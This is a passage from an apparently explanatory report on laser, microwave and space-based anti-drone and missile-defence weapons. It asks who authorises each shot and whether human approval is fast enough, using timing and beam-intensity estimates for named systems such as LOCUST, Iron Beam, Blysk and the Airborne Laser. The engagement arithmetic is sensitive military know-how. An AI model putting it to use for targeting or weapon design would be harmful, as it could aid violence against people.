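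Software would also need a confidence threshold, a score below which it may not classify an object as hostile. The threshold is hard to set because the result depends on how rare hostile objects are. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 objects are hostile, and the software correctly flags 95% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It flags 19 hostile objects and about 20 harmless ones, so more than half of its targets would be mistakes. Even a low error rate produces many mistakes when there are many drones. Officials counted more than 27,000 within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, according to Funk and Toropin. If software wrongly fired at one in every thousand, it would make 27 mistakes in half a year. The threshold also has to be based on tests in similar conditions, because the aiming networks at the Naval Postgraduate School did much worse on an unfamiliar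 drone.

When the data conflict or the score is too low, the safest default is to hold fire and let a person decide. On the border, this might let a drug delivery through, but at a base under attack it could let through a drone carrying explosives, so a commander there might reasonably accept a lower threshold.

The same data would help a weapon that still needs a person to approve every shot. In the drone raid with mixed traffic, a reliable register that removed friendly objects from the queue would raise the operator's total from 3 or 4 drones to 7.

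## Who fires the lasers and microwaves on ships and land

In public demonstrations of laser and microwave weapons, a person has usually given the command to fire, while software tracked the target and aimed. Less is known about their use in combat, because armed forces and manufacturers publicise power, range and cost far more readily than who authorises a shot. "Unclear" in the table marks weapons whose test reports don't specify who authorises a shot.

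| Weapon | User | Power | The decision to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaWS | US Navy, 2014–17 | 30 kW | A sailor aimed it by hand; the captain could order its use in defence |
| HELIOS | US Navy | 60 kW | Unclear |
| DragonFire | Royal Navy, from 2027 | Reportedly about 50 kW | Unclear |
| LOCUST | US Army and border agency | 20 kW, or 30 kW in the newest version | An operator presses a fire button |
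| Leonidas | US Army prototype | No comparable figure | Operators fire at a whole group |
| Iron Beam | Israel | About 100 kW | Commanders choose between laser and missile; approval of each shot unclear |
| Blysk | A private unit in Ukraine | 4 kW | An operator works at screens; approval of each shot unclear |
| Tryzub-3000 | Ukrainian forces | 3 kW | "Automatic" and "semi-autonomous" modes; the steps they cover are unclear |

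### From the USS Ponce to HELIOS

The Laser Weapon System, or LaWS, spent three years in the Persian Gulf aboard the USS Ponce, an old transport ship the US Navy had turned into a floating base. In trials in late 2014, its crew shot down a drone and hit targets mounted on a small boat. In December 2014, Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, then chief of naval research, told reporters that the captain had the authority to defend the ship with the laser. The Navy never reported firing LaWS at an enemy, so the deployment is weak evidence on whether a captain and a sailor with a handheld controller would have been quick enough in a real attack.

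HELIOS (High-Energy Laser with Integrated Optical Dazzler and Surveillance) is twice as powerful and sits on the destroyer USS Preble. *ВМС США впервые испытали лазерную систему Helios против воздушной цели* (Соколов, 2025) describes a test in late 2024 against a target that imitated a cruise missile. A photo caption in *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights* (Ceder, 2026) describes the Preble's target as an unmanned aerial vehicle. If both describe the same test, both could be right, since the Navy had already used a drone to imitate a cruise missile in a 2022 test on land. Such a drone may be slower or flimsier than a real missile.

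The HELIOS laser works with Aegis, the combat system that runs a destroyer's radar and missiles. In some Aegis modes a person approves each engagement, and in one the system fires by itself at targets that meet preset rules. A laser attached to Aegis could in principle work either way, and a photograph of the beam doesn't show which mode the crew had chosen.

In September 2026, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, issued a directive to get lasers to sailors as soon as possible. "The question is no longer whether these systems work," he wrote. He argued that cheap, mass-produced drones are overtaxing traditional munitions, and Ceder connects this to the US military having fired a large share of its interceptors in the Iran war. Lasers would ease that ammunition shortage whether a person or a machine authorised the shots.

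*British Navy ships to carry drone-zapping lasers by 2027* (Sprenger, 2024) reports that Britain's DragonFire should be ready for Royal Navy ships in 2027, five years earlier than once planned. The article gives an expected price of £10 per shot but does not identify who will authorise firing. New procurement rules helped by allowing a "minimum deployable capability", which means putting a promising weapon into service early and fixing its faults later. Many of those early faults will result in missed drones if a person approves every shot, but if the software also chose the targets, sailors would discover its identification errors in service.

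In November 2025, the Ministry of Defence announced a £316 million DragonFire contract and said the laser had shot down drones capable of 650 kilometres an hour at a test range in the Hebrides. A drone at that speed takes 22 seconds to fly from 5 kilometres away to 1 kilometre away, which is enough time for three of the 7-second firing cycles in the earlier drone raid. An operator who took 10 seconds to decide on each drone would stop only one if the decisions began when the drones were 5 kilometres away, but all three if they began at 10 kilometres.

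### What the sea does to a laser

Ships suit lasers because they have room for bulky equipment, and a large warship has much more spare power and cooling than a truck. But moist sea air weakens the beam, and salt spray settles on the optics. The ship also rolls, and a one-degree roll would move an uncorrected beam 87 metres off target at 5 kilometres. The laser therefore needs automatic stabilisation even when a sailor gives every command to fire.

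The horizon shortens the warning a crew gets, as in the sea-skimming example, but it hardly limits the laser's useful range. A mirror 15 metres above the water has a line of sight to a missile flying at 5 metres from about 22 kilometres away, well beyond the distance at which a present-day shipboard laser could damage it.

An attack from several sides is harder to stop, because masts and the bridge block part of a laser's view. Suppose a ship has one laser at each end and neither can fire past the middle of the ship. With no time spent on decisions, each laser could stop at most 11 drones in the drone raid. The two could stop 22 if the attackers divided evenly between bow and stern, but only 11 if they all came from one end, and faster decisions would not let the other laser hit them.

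### LOCUST

AeroVironment's LOCUST is probably the laser US forces have used most. *Pentagon Demonstrates Laser Weapons for Hegseth* (Keller, 2026) reports that the military first deployed it overseas in 2022 and that it shot down several drones from the deck of the aircraft carrier USS George H.W. Bush in October 2025. It was also the laser used in the Texas shootings. *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine* (Cook, November 2026) reports that the US military had acknowledged using lasers against drones in the Middle East, without saying which ones or how often.

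AeroVironment says an operator presses a fire button, and software then runs the safety checks. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll fired a LOCUST with an Xbox controller at White Sands in May, a month before Hegseth fired one. Software presumably held the beam on the target for both men, although the controller makes the weapon look hand-steered.

The Army's newest version, the LOCUST X3, has a 30-kilowatt beam. *Army awards AeroVironment nearly $500M contract for laser weapons* (Lawrence, 2026) reports AeroVironment's claims that a shot costs less than $5 and that the laser brings down drones several kilometres away. Aaron Westman of AeroVironment says the laser's job is to "thin the herd", destroying many drones cheaply so that the supply of expensive interceptors lasts longer.

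Requiring a person to approve each shot might only slightly reduce the number of drones this laser stops, even when it is thinning out a swarm, the kind of task in which approvals should matter most. If a 30-kilowatt beam differed from the 50-kilowatt one in the drone raid only in power, its dwell time would rise from 5 seconds to a little over 8. It would stop 7 drones if a machine made the decisions and 6 if a person approved each shot during the previous one. At shorter ranges, the dwell time falls and the gap widens.

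LOCUST can also connect to Lattice, Anduril's command software, which is part of an Army prototype. This connection could bring in targets from distant sensors and give the operator more time. Lattice would also be a convenient place to add automatic target selection later, because the laser would need little change.

### Leonidas and the twelve drones

Leonidas is a microwave weapon made by Epirus. At White Sands in June, operators fired an Army prototype based on it at a swarm of 12 drones, and Scoles writes that the drones fell "nearly in unison". An operator who took 10 seconds over the decision would have spent less than a second per drone, too little time for anyone to identify and approve them one by one.

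The decision was also much easier than it would be in combat, because a crew on a test range knows that everything in front of the weapon is a target. Even if each drone counted as a separate trial, twelve successes would be compatible with a weapon that misses about one drone in five. Epirus said that it disabled 49 drones with a single burst in a larger test in August 2025. That result is more impressive, but the claim comes from the weapon's maker.

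Keller lists the output of every laser at the June event in kilowatts, up to a 300-kilowatt Lockheed Martin model called Valkyrie, but gives no output figure for the microwave weapons. Such a figure would be less informative for them because their effect depends so much on beam width, pulse length and the drones' shielding.

The event also included a microwave version of Coyote, a small Raytheon interceptor that has to fly towards the drones before it can affect them. As with a missile, the operator must launch it early enough for it to arrive, so the speed of the microwaves gives the operator almost no extra time to decide.

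### American plans to buy in bulk

In March 2026, Michael Dodd, a senior Pentagon official, said the department planned to field directed-energy weapons at scale within 36 months. By then it had sent only a handful of lasers overseas for operational testing (Keller, 2026, *The Pentagon wants to field laser weapons at scale within 3 years*). Hegseth told Congress in April that the Pentagon would buy "tens to hundreds" in the coming years, and the department has requested a record $2 billion for directed-energy research and development in 2027.

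The Army's laser numbers are small but growing. In June it planned to field up to 24 counter-drone lasers over five years. Lawrence reports that in September AeroVironment expected to deliver "well into the dozens" over the next few years but gave no exact number. *Laser Weapons Will Be Deployed At Cape Canaveral Spaceport* (Altman, 2026) reports that some lasers will guard U.S. sites, including the launch pads in Florida.

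The Army and Navy also plan to spend $676 million over five years on a 150-kilowatt laser in a shipping container, meant to stop cruise missiles. The laser is part of Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence. The Pentagon has promised a Golden Dome demonstration that includes directed energy, which Keller (2026), in *The US military wants to showcase battle-ready laser weapons by 2028*, dates to the summer of 2028. Using a laser against cruise missiles could put more pressure on human decisions than LOCUST does, because a cruise missile may be within a laser's range for only 17 seconds.

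Officials blame the slow start on manufacturing and on the armed services. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said "manufacturability, reliability and integration" had held back earlier programmes. Aviation Week's *Directed Energy Proven, Ready To Scale, Pentagon Official Says* says that the technology is ready and the services need to buy in. Philip Perconti, a former Army chief scientist who now works for the contractor Leonardo DRS, told Scoles that delicate optics are hard to make rugged enough for a vehicle.

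None of them mentions operators who decide too slowly. People who want a bigger budget have a reason to describe problems that money can solve, so their silence is only modest evidence that slow decisions aren't a problem. But if the Pentagon thought human approval made these lasers useless against drones, it would presumably want to fix that before ordering dozens of them.

### Iron Beam's contradictory record

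Iron Beam, built mainly by the Israeli company Rafael, has the largest reported number of combat kills and the most confusing history. The main claims come from The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system*, from Zomer (2026), in *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline*, and from Cazalet (2026), in *Ukrainian laser weapon achieves first confirmed kill against Russian jet-powered Geran*:

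- **October 2024:** Israeli lasers shoot down about 40 drones launched by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group.
- **September 2025:** The Defence Ministry announces that Iron Beam is operational.
- **28 December 2025:** The ministry delivers the first system to the air force.
- **12 March 2026:** The military acknowledges that it is not using the laser regularly in the war with Iran.
- **1 May 2026:** The air force explains that it needs 14 batteries for a significant effect.
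- **August 2026:** A senior defence official says that only one system has arrived and that it still isn't operational.
- **November 2026:** Sources expect lasers to be better integrated into Israel's defences by the end of the year.

Some of the confusion arises because the same name covers both the developmental lasers that shot down the 40 drones and the later system delivered in December 2025. "Operational" also has more than one meaning. When the ministry's director-general, Amir Baram, declared "full operational maturity" in 2025, he was referring to interceptions in simulated scenarios. The official who spoke in August meant that the air force could not yet use the weapon.

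Other parts are harder to reconcile. In May the air force said that it had used Iron Beam "less", which suggests that it had used it at least a little. That is odd for a weapon that wasn't ready, but perhaps the air force fired the older prototypes. Zomer reported that the ministry had ordered no more systems, yet three months later The Jerusalem Post wrote that Israel was making strong progress in building them. The ministry may have placed an order in the meantime, or Rafael may have been building ahead of one, since Zomer also says that it was still manufacturing the systems.

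The geometry alone makes the explanation about 14 batteries plausible. A laser with a range of 10 kilometres covers about 314 square kilometres, or 1.4% of Israel, so 14 of them with no overlap would cover about a fifth of the country. A laser can protect only what is near it, however fast its crew decides. Many of Iran's weapons were also unsuitable targets for lasers. Some of The Jerusalem Post's sources expect that lasers won't be able to stop long-range ballistic missiles for another five to ten years or longer.

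It is harder to explain why the system was not ready. Earlier in 2026, Rafael's chairman, Yuval Steinitz, estimated that the remaining work would take several days, but in August the company's senior officials still said the system needed adjustments. The ministry has not disclosed the main reason, and Zomer suggests that budget pressure contributed. Nothing in the reports points to a dispute about who authorises fire, though one is possible.

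In tests announced on 30 June, the Israeli military ran its Iron Beam laser from the command centre of Iron Dome, its short-range missile defence. *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that commanders will be able to switch between missile and laser depending on the threat, cost and availability. Greenberg doesn't say whether a commander will approve each laser shot or only set the preference and let software assign the targets.

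Greenberg says Iron Beam takes four to five seconds to engage a target after locking on. If it took two seconds to move to the next target, it would work at almost the same rate as the laser in the drone raid. One operator approving the next target while the laser fired would therefore fall somewhat behind, but two would keep up.

### Russian and Chinese claims

Russia and China have shown lasers but released little information that outsiders can check. In May 2022, Yury Borisov, then Russia's deputy prime minister, said that a laser called Zadira had burned a drone 5 kilometres away within five seconds. A US defence official replied that the United States had seen nothing to corroborate the use of lasers in Ukraine. Cazalet notes that Russian, Turkish and some American claims of laser use came without footage and remain unverified. China displayed a large naval laser, the LY-1, at its military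 parade in September 2025. Borisov's claim and the parade don't show whether either laser can fire without a person's approval.

### Ukraine's small lasers

On 25 November 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the office of Ukraine's president, announced that a Ukrainian laser called Blysk had shot down a jet-powered Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone. He called it a world first. Cazalet examined the footage, which shows a drone losing height before it crashed, and concluded that it was almost certainly the newer Geran-4. The shot may well be the first to bring down a jet-powered Geran, but Israel's lasers had shot down drones in combat two years earlier.

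A private air-defence team used a laser to shoot down a jet-powered Geran drone, according to Militarnyi's *Private Air Defense Shoots Down Jet-Powered Geran Drone Using Ukrainian Laser* (2026). Footage makes the shootdown better documented than most combat claims, though it came from an official of a country at war. Ukraine lets companies defend their own sites and others under the air force's operational command, so the state directs the unit, but it is unclear from the article whether an air force officer has to approve each shot.

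Blysk is a 4-kilowatt laser, far less powerful than the American lasers, but it fires at targets no more than a kilometre away. If 60% of its light reached the drone in a spot just under 3 centimetres across, each square centimetre would receive about as much power as it would from the earlier 50-kilowatt laser at 5 kilometres. The maker, Carmine Sky, says the laser needs several seconds to burn through a Shahed, which fits that estimate.

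The laser's one-kilometre range leaves very little time to stop a jet-powered drone. If the drone flies at 150 metres a second and the laser stands beside the target, the drone crosses that kilometre in 6.7 seconds. Even if the beam came on as soon as the drone was in range, a five-second dwell would end with the drone only 250 metres away. No person could start deciding at one kilometre and fire in time. But a radar that detected the drone at 2.5 kilometres would give the operator 10 seconds to approve the shot before the drone came into range.

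A drone that flies past the laser is easier. In 24 Канал's *Что видно и слышно при работе украинского боевого лазера "Блыск"*, Ruslan Dumbadze, Carmine Sky's technical director, describes a path of nearly two kilometres through the laser's reach, as the drone approaches and then flies away. At 150 metres a second, that takes about 13 seconds. A photograph with the article shows an operator at a row of monitors, but Dumbadze describes only the tracking and heating, not the command to fire.

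Weather was a bigger problem for the Blysk laser at first than speed was. Militarnyi's *Blysk Anti-Drone Laser System Enters Combat Duty in Kyiv, Carmine Sky Says* (2026) reports that the laser engaged no targets in its first few days on duty in early November, which Carmine Sky blamed on cloud and fog. Rain and snow can also shorten the laser's range, and the company was still testing the system in December.

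The other Ukrainian laser, the Tryzub-3000, comes closest to a public claim of automatic fire. It has "automatic and semi-autonomous modes", a guidance system that uses AI, and a crew of two, a spotter and an operator, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Air Defense Forces Begin Combat Deployment of the Tryzub Laser* (2026). Militarnyi doesn't explain whether "automatic" means that the laser fires by itself or only that it finds and follows targets by itself. The American definitions would count the first as an autonomous weapon and the second as a semi-autonomous one.

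The changing claims about Tryzub's range are a reason to read its other specifications cautiously. In April 2025, its backers said it could destroy reconnaissance drones at up to 5 kilometres. By November 2026, the developer's figure was 1.5 kilometres. The laser can also blind a Shahed's heat-sensing camera from up to 5 kilometres away, and in tests this made one drone veer off course. A serviceman working with the laser said jet-powered Shaheds were still a challenge.

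Brave1, a Ukrainian government technology programme, counts at least seven teams working on laser air defence and describes the field as experimental. Beskrestnov has called the technology very complex and expensive. Private units still rely mainly on interceptor drones and remotely controlled machine guns. *From laser to F-16 cannon* (Katola, 2026) reports that a third of Russia's jet drones got through Ukraine's defences in October and that a presidential adviser thinks it is too soon to discuss mass-producing the laser.

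### Whether slow decisions have been the limit

Slow human decisions don't appear as the cause of any of these failures. Israel had too few lasers, and the one it received wasn't ready. Fog kept Blysk idle in Kyiv. In Texas, the crews shot at the wrong objects. In the earlier calculations, the shortage of lasers also matters more than the speed of approval. In the drone raid, one operator who approved targets while the laser was firing stopped 7 drones, and a machine that took half a second to decide on each stopped 10. A second laser with its own operator would raise the 7 to 14, though thick fog would reduce all these numbers to zero.

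The public record is biased toward successes, though. Armed forces publish footage of drones falling, and a drone that escaped while an operator hesitated would rarely make the news. Israel has reported about 40 successes but not how many drones it targeted with lasers and failed to stop, or why. Most of the known shots were also at one drone or a few, while the argument for machine decisions is strongest in a saturation attack. The microwave tests against 12 and 49 drones came closer to such an attack, but they took place on a test range, where nobody has to tell friend from foe.

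Jet-powered drones could change the answer because, Cook reports, they leave Ukraine less time to detect and shoot. A third getting through is a serious failure rate, but that figure covers every kind of Ukrainian defence and doesn't separate drones that nobody detected from those that defenders shot at and missed, had no weapon near, or got permission to shoot at too late. Ukraine's commanders could tell these apart by logging when each drone appeared on radar, when it came into range and when someone gave permission to fire. A few weeks of these logs would be better evidence of whether people can approve shots fast enough than the demonstrations so far.

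## Lasers on aircraft and weapons in space

Many military aircraft already carry lasers that fire without anyone approving the shot. These lasers jam heat-seeking missiles by shining into the seeker, the sensor that steers the missile towards a hot engine. Northrop Grumman's product page *CIRCM* says the company has put its jammers on more than 1,500 aircraft of 80 types.

### Jammers that blind heat-seeking missiles

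Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Advanced threat infrared countermeasures/common missile warning system (ATIRCM/CMWS)* describes how one American jammer works. Sensors on the aircraft detect a missile, and software rejects false alarms and points a turret at it. The turret's own infrared tracker finds the missile, and the jammer directs its beam into the missile's seeker. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the warning system also determines whether the missile is homing on the aircraft and whether the countermeasures have worked. Software therefore handles almost the whole engagement, including identification and the decision to fire.

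A shoulder-fired missile can arrive within a few seconds, according to Leonardo's *DIRCM Explained* (2022), so aircrews don't approve each use of the jammer. Leonardo sells jammers, but arithmetic supports its claim. A missile averaging 600 metres a second covers 3 kilometres in 5 seconds, while the crew of the USS Carney needed at least 9 seconds to deal with a ballistic missile. The aircrew can still decide beforehand whether to switch the jammer from standby to active. The turret then acts only when the warning system reports a launch, whereas older jammers radiated constantly, according to BAE Systems' *What are infrared countermeasures*.

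This arrangement has drawn little objection partly because of the need for speed, but also because the jammer has a narrow target and a brief, local effect. It acts only against a missile already flying at the aircraft, which is a threat whoever launched it. If the alarm is false, the beam mostly shines into empty air. Northrop Grumman cites more than a million flight hours of experience. If there were one false alarm every 100 hours, the jammer would have been used needlessly more than 10,000 times. That would matter little for a jammer but would be intolerable for a laser that burned its targets.

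These jammers don't affect missiles that home by radar, which is one reason air forces also want lasers that can destroy a missile.

### The Airborne Laser

The largest attempt at a destructive airborne laser was the US Airborne Laser, a Boeing 747 with a megawatt-class chemical laser that fired through its nose. It was meant to destroy ballistic missiles in their boost phase, the first minutes of flight, when the engines are still burning. A boosting missile is bright and has not yet released its warheads or decoys (National Research Council, *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense*, 2012).

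On 11 February 2010, the aircraft destroyed a short-range missile off the California coast. The Missile Defense Agency's *Airborne Laser Test Bed Successful in Lethal Intercept Experiment* (2010) says that the aircraft's sensors detected the missile within seconds of launch. One low-energy laser tracked the missile and another measured the disturbance in the air. The main laser then heated the missile until its structure failed, less than two minutes after launch.

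Less than an hour later, the aircraft fired at a second missile and did not destroy it. The Missile Defense Agency said the laser had met all its test criteria and stopped early, but a Boeing manager told SpaceNews that an anomaly had made the system shut itself down. In September, a software error pushed the beam off centre and the safety system cut it off, according to DefenceTalk's *Update on airborne laser test bed experiment*. Another attempt failed in October. Counting an earlier success on 3 February, the aircraft destroyed two missiles in five known attempts that year. Slow human decisions are not among the causes given for the failures in these accounts.

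The accounts don't make clear who authorised the shots. Air Force Flight Test Center's *February 3, 2010* says the battle management system issued "engagement and target location instructions" to the system that aimed the laser. The National Research Council writes that the aircraft would "operate autonomously to identify threats", which covers identification but not necessarily permission to fire.

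A person on board might have had time to give permission. The National Research Council puts the time between detecting a launch and the end of the boost phase at between about 60 seconds and 250 seconds. If tracking and aiming took 20 seconds and the dwell time was 10 seconds, a 60-second window would leave 30 seconds for a decision. That could be enough for an officer with clear orders, but hardly enough to brief a president. For interceptors launched from the ground or sea, the council concluded that the commander on the spot would need authority in advance. It added that range would make such a defence infeasible even if the decision were instantaneous.

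Range was also the Airborne Laser's main weakness. The Missile Defense Agency spoke of "hundreds of kilometers", but Robert Gates, then defence secretary, told Congress in 2009 that the first test would be from 85 miles (about 137 kilometres). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's Next for Airborne Laser?* (2010) quotes him as saying that the aircraft would have to orbit inside Iran to hit an Iranian missile, and that firing from a useful distance would take a laser 20 to 30 times as powerful. Because a beam's intensity falls with the square of distance, that much power would extend an 85-mile range to roughly 380 to 470 miles, ignoring losses in the air.

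The National Research Council describes a laser spot about a metre across at several hundred kilometres. A megawatt spread over that spot delivers only about 127 watts per square centimetre, a third of the intensity that the 50-kilowatt laser in the drone raid puts on a drone 5 kilometres away. The beam could still destroy a missile, because it only has to weaken the metal enough for internal pressure or the force of acceleration to break it.

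Gates estimated that a working force of airborne lasers would need 10 to 20 aircraft at $1.5 billion each. The Pentagon put the only one built into storage in 2012, after 16 years and $5 billion, according to Collina and Davenport's *Airborne Laser Mothballed*.

### Why later airborne lasers stalled

Electric lasers removed the need for tanks of chemicals, but the projects that followed didn't produce a weapon in service either.

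| Project | Aircraft | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Tactical Laser | NC-130H transport | Hit a target on the ground with a chemical laser of about 100 kW; the Air Force then stopped development |
| HELLADS | Tactical aircraft | Aimed for 150 kW; work faded after tests in 2015 |
| Low Power Laser Demonstrator | High-altitude drone | The Missile Defense Agency dropped it after the Pentagon's research chief voiced doubts in 2020 |
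| AHEL | AC-130J gunship | Ran at high power on the ground; the Air Force dropped the flight test in 2024 |
| SHiELD | Fighter jet | Ended by 2024 without a laser pod on a fighter |

SHiELD was closest in purpose to a jammer, since its laser was meant to protect a fighter from incoming missiles. In 2019, a ground-based substitute laser shot down several air-launched missiles. The Air Force had hoped to fly the full system in 2021, but later postponed the flight to 2025. Its programme manager confirmed in *Another Dead End for Airborne Lasers* (2024) that the work had ended and that no fighter had carried the laser.

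Weight and power were the hardest problems. Rob Afzal, a laser specialist at Lockheed Martin, which built SHiELD's laser, said "there is no room for anything on a tactical fighter", according to TWZ's *U.S. Military Laser Weapon Programs Are Facing A Reality Check*. The 50-kilowatt laser in the drone raid gives off about 117 kilowatts of heat while it fires. A ship can pass that heat to its cooling plant, but a fighter has to carry everything in a pod or fit it into an airframe that is already full.

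Vibration and airflow make it harder to keep the beam on the aimpoint. Laser Wars' *The Air Force Is Taking Another Run at Airborne Laser Weapons* describes a request for a lightweight turret, with optics about 10 centimetres across, that could hold a beam steady in flight at 0.8 times the speed of sound. A mirror of that width focuses the beam to a spot about 5 centimetres across at 5 kilometres. The slight vibration in the earlier aiming example would move that spot by nearly twice its width. The air rushing round the turret also forms eddies of different density, which bend the beam as it leaves the aircraft.

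Flight has some advantages for a laser. Air at high altitude is thin and dry, and an aircraft moving at 240 metres a second takes less than half a millisecond to leave behind the air its beam has heated. But Mike Griffin, the research chief who doubted the drone project, argued that one aircraft can't carry a powerful enough laser and its supporting equipment to the altitude the laser needs.

Governments are again trying to put lasers on aircraft. The US Air Force planned to start a new airborne laser programme in fiscal year 2027. In April 2026, the head of the Missile Defense Agency told Congress that the agency was "all in" on directed energy and was concentrating on uncrewed aircraft, according to Laser Wars' *The US Military Wants Laser-Armed Drones for Domestic Air Defense*. Newdick (2026) reports in *Airborne Laser Weapon For Tactical Aircraft Being Developed By Germany* that Germany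 has awarded a contract for preliminary work on a laser that its combat aircraft could use against drones and cruise missiles.

The time available to approve a shot would depend on what the aircraft was defending. From 10 kilometres up, a radar can in principle detect a sea-skimming missile about 420 kilometres away, against 27 kilometres for the ship in the earlier example. Even at 900 metres a second, a missile takes nearly eight minutes to cover that distance. A missile closing on the aircraft itself at a kilometre a second crosses the last 5 kilometres in 5 seconds. The same laser might reasonably fire automatically to protect its own aircraft but wait for a person's approval when protecting a ship.

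### Signal delays in orbit

Distance alone rarely prevents a person on the ground from controlling a weapon in space. A radio signal takes about 3 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and 0.12 seconds to reach geostationary orbit, where satellites stay above the same point on the equator. Receiving a picture from that height and sending back a command adds about a quarter of a second. If a weapon in low orbit relays both signals through a geostationary satellite, the delay is about half a second. Processing adds more, but the total delay is still small compared with the 10 seconds a person might take to decide.

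A missile travelling at 7 kilometres a second moves 3.5 kilometres in half a second, so the weapon has to do its own tracking and aiming.

Broken links are a bigger problem than slow ones. A satellite 550 kilometres up stays in view of a ground station for about ten minutes at most, so continuous control needs relay satellites or many stations. An enemy would also have good reason to jam the signals. A weapon that holds fire when it loses contact may fail during the attack it was built to stop, but if it can fire on its own, a communications fault could cause it to attack.

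The length of the boost phase also matters. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022) puts it at three to five minutes for today's intercontinental missiles. Solid-fuel missiles have shorter boost phases. *The "Golden Dome"*, a 2026 conference abstract, puts theirs at about 170 seconds and notes that a missile from the nearest Russian base could hit Seattle after boosting for only 150 seconds.

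### Emil Michael's ninety seconds

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, gave the best-known example of a space weapon that supposedly can't wait for a person to decide. Describing his dispute with the AI company Anthropic in March 2026, he imagined the United States having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports his view that a human operator might not be able to identify the target. He said an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would happen in space and "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you".

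Michael was talking about Golden Dome, whose planned space interceptors need not be directed-energy weapons. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) calls such an interceptor "essentially a big bullet", and *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes satellites that would ram missiles while the missiles are still in their boost phase.

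The time left for a decision depends heavily on the type of weapon. Suppose that detecting a missile and working out its path takes 20 seconds, and that the nearest satellite is 300 kilometres away. An interceptor averaging 6 kilometres a second would take 50 seconds to cover that distance, while a hypothetical laser would have to hold its beam on the missile for 10 seconds.

| Part of the 90 seconds | Interceptor | Laser |
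|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | 20 s | 20 s |
| Reach the target | 50 s | 0.001 s |
| Damage the target | Instant | 10 s |
| Left for a decision | 20 s | 60 s |

The person has a full minute to decide with a laser and 20 seconds with an interceptor. Twenty seconds is the slow end of the range that the Carney's commander gave, so a trained crew with a plan might decide in time. The margin disappears if detection is late or the nearest interceptor is further away.

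Waiting for a person to decide mainly makes the interceptor system more expensive. If nobody has to decide, the interceptor has 70 seconds to fly and can reach a target 420 kilometres away. A 10-second decision cuts that to 360 kilometres, so each satellite covers about a quarter less area and the country needs roughly 36% more of them. With a 170-second window, the same decision would require only about 15% more. These figures ignore the interceptor's acceleration time, but they agree with the finding by Lair and colleagues that a missile's burn time is a key factor in the size of the constellation. They estimate that it would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, so 36% more could cost many billions of dollars. A government might reasonably decide on financial grounds that human approval isn't worth that much.

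Michael also doesn't make clear which 90 seconds he means. At five times the speed of sound, a missile takes over an hour and a half to travel 10,000 kilometres, and even an intercontinental missile from North Korea takes about 40 minutes to reach Boston. The 90 seconds could be what remains of the boost phase after detection, or the last part of the flight after a very late warning.

He told Pirate Wires (2026) that artificial intelligence might have to work out whether an object was a decoy or part of the missile, and choose a weapon to suit its trajectory. But decoys are mainly a problem in the midcourse phase, when the engines have stopped and the warhead coasts through space. The American Physical Society estimates that this phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes for a North Korean missile. Software may well be essential for telling a warhead from a decoy balloon, since people can't do it by eye,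 but a person could still have several minutes to act on the result.

During the boost phase, the harder question is whether the rocket is an attack. China launches satellites more than once a week on average, and the rockets carrying them also produce bright plumes. A rocket's path will usually show whether it is carrying a satellite or attacking, though perhaps not in the first few seconds. Shooting down a satellite launch by mistake would destroy another country's rocket, possibly over its own territory, so the risk isn't necessarily low just because the weapon is in space. People can help prevent such a mistake by supplying advance notice of launches and knowledge of the political situation before the 90 seconds begin.

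Michael also said, correctly, that it is impractical to station people in orbit to see, target and shoot the missile, but the operators can sit on the ground, a few milliseconds away by radio. Detecting and tracking the missile, choosing among thousands of satellites and steering the interceptor all have to be automatic, but a person can still give permission to fire, at least against a single missile.

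One person can't approve every target in a salvo separately, because ten missiles at 10 seconds each would take 100 seconds. A single approval covering all ten would still fit in the time available, and ten missiles rising from one country within a minute would be much easier to recognise as an attack than one. Scoles reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that stopping ten intercontinental missiles launched almost together would take about 7,800 interceptor satellites.

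Griffin doubts that this kind of interception is feasible. In the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Boost Phase Missile Defense from Space Virtual Transcript* (2025), he and Lisa Porter, his former deputy, argue that weapons in orbit generally can't reach a missile before its engines stop. Griffin supports space-based defence but thinks it will have to hit objects in midcourse. If he is right, the time pressure in Michael's scenario largely disappears.

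### Power and heat in orbit

A laser in orbit could hit a boosting missile almost at once, which avoids Griffin and Porter's objection about travel time. In 2003, the American Physical Society's newspaper reported that a space-based laser experiment was planned for 2012, but the experiment never flew. In 2019, Griffin shelved a proposed orbital particle-beam weapon.

In space, no air blurs or absorbs the beam, but it still spreads with distance. Infrared light from a 30-centimetre mirror would cover a spot more than 3 metres wide at 1,000 kilometres. A 3-metre mirror would narrow the spot to about a third of a metre, but it would be harder to launch and keep steady.

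Suppose a satellite carries a one-megawatt laser that turns 30% of its electricity into light. One 10-second shot uses 33 megajoules of electricity and leaves 23 megajoules of heat. With 100 square metres of solar panels that convert 30% of sunlight, the satellite needs about 14 minutes in full sun to collect the energy for that shot. A satellite in low orbit can spend a third of its time in the Earth's shadow.

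Heat is also harder to remove from a satellite than from a ship, because there is no air or water to carry it away and the satellite can only radiate it. A panel at room temperature gives off about 400 watts per square metre, so 100 square metres would take around ten minutes to radiate the heat from one shot. Batteries could store power for several shots, and melting wax could absorb the heat, but each shot would need more than 100 kilograms of wax.

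Such a satellite could fire a few times and would then need a long time to recharge and cool. During an attack by ten missiles, the number of charged and cool satellites within range would matter more than the speed of each firing decision. These delays would also give people plenty of time between attacks to review what the weapon had done.

### The 2028 demonstration

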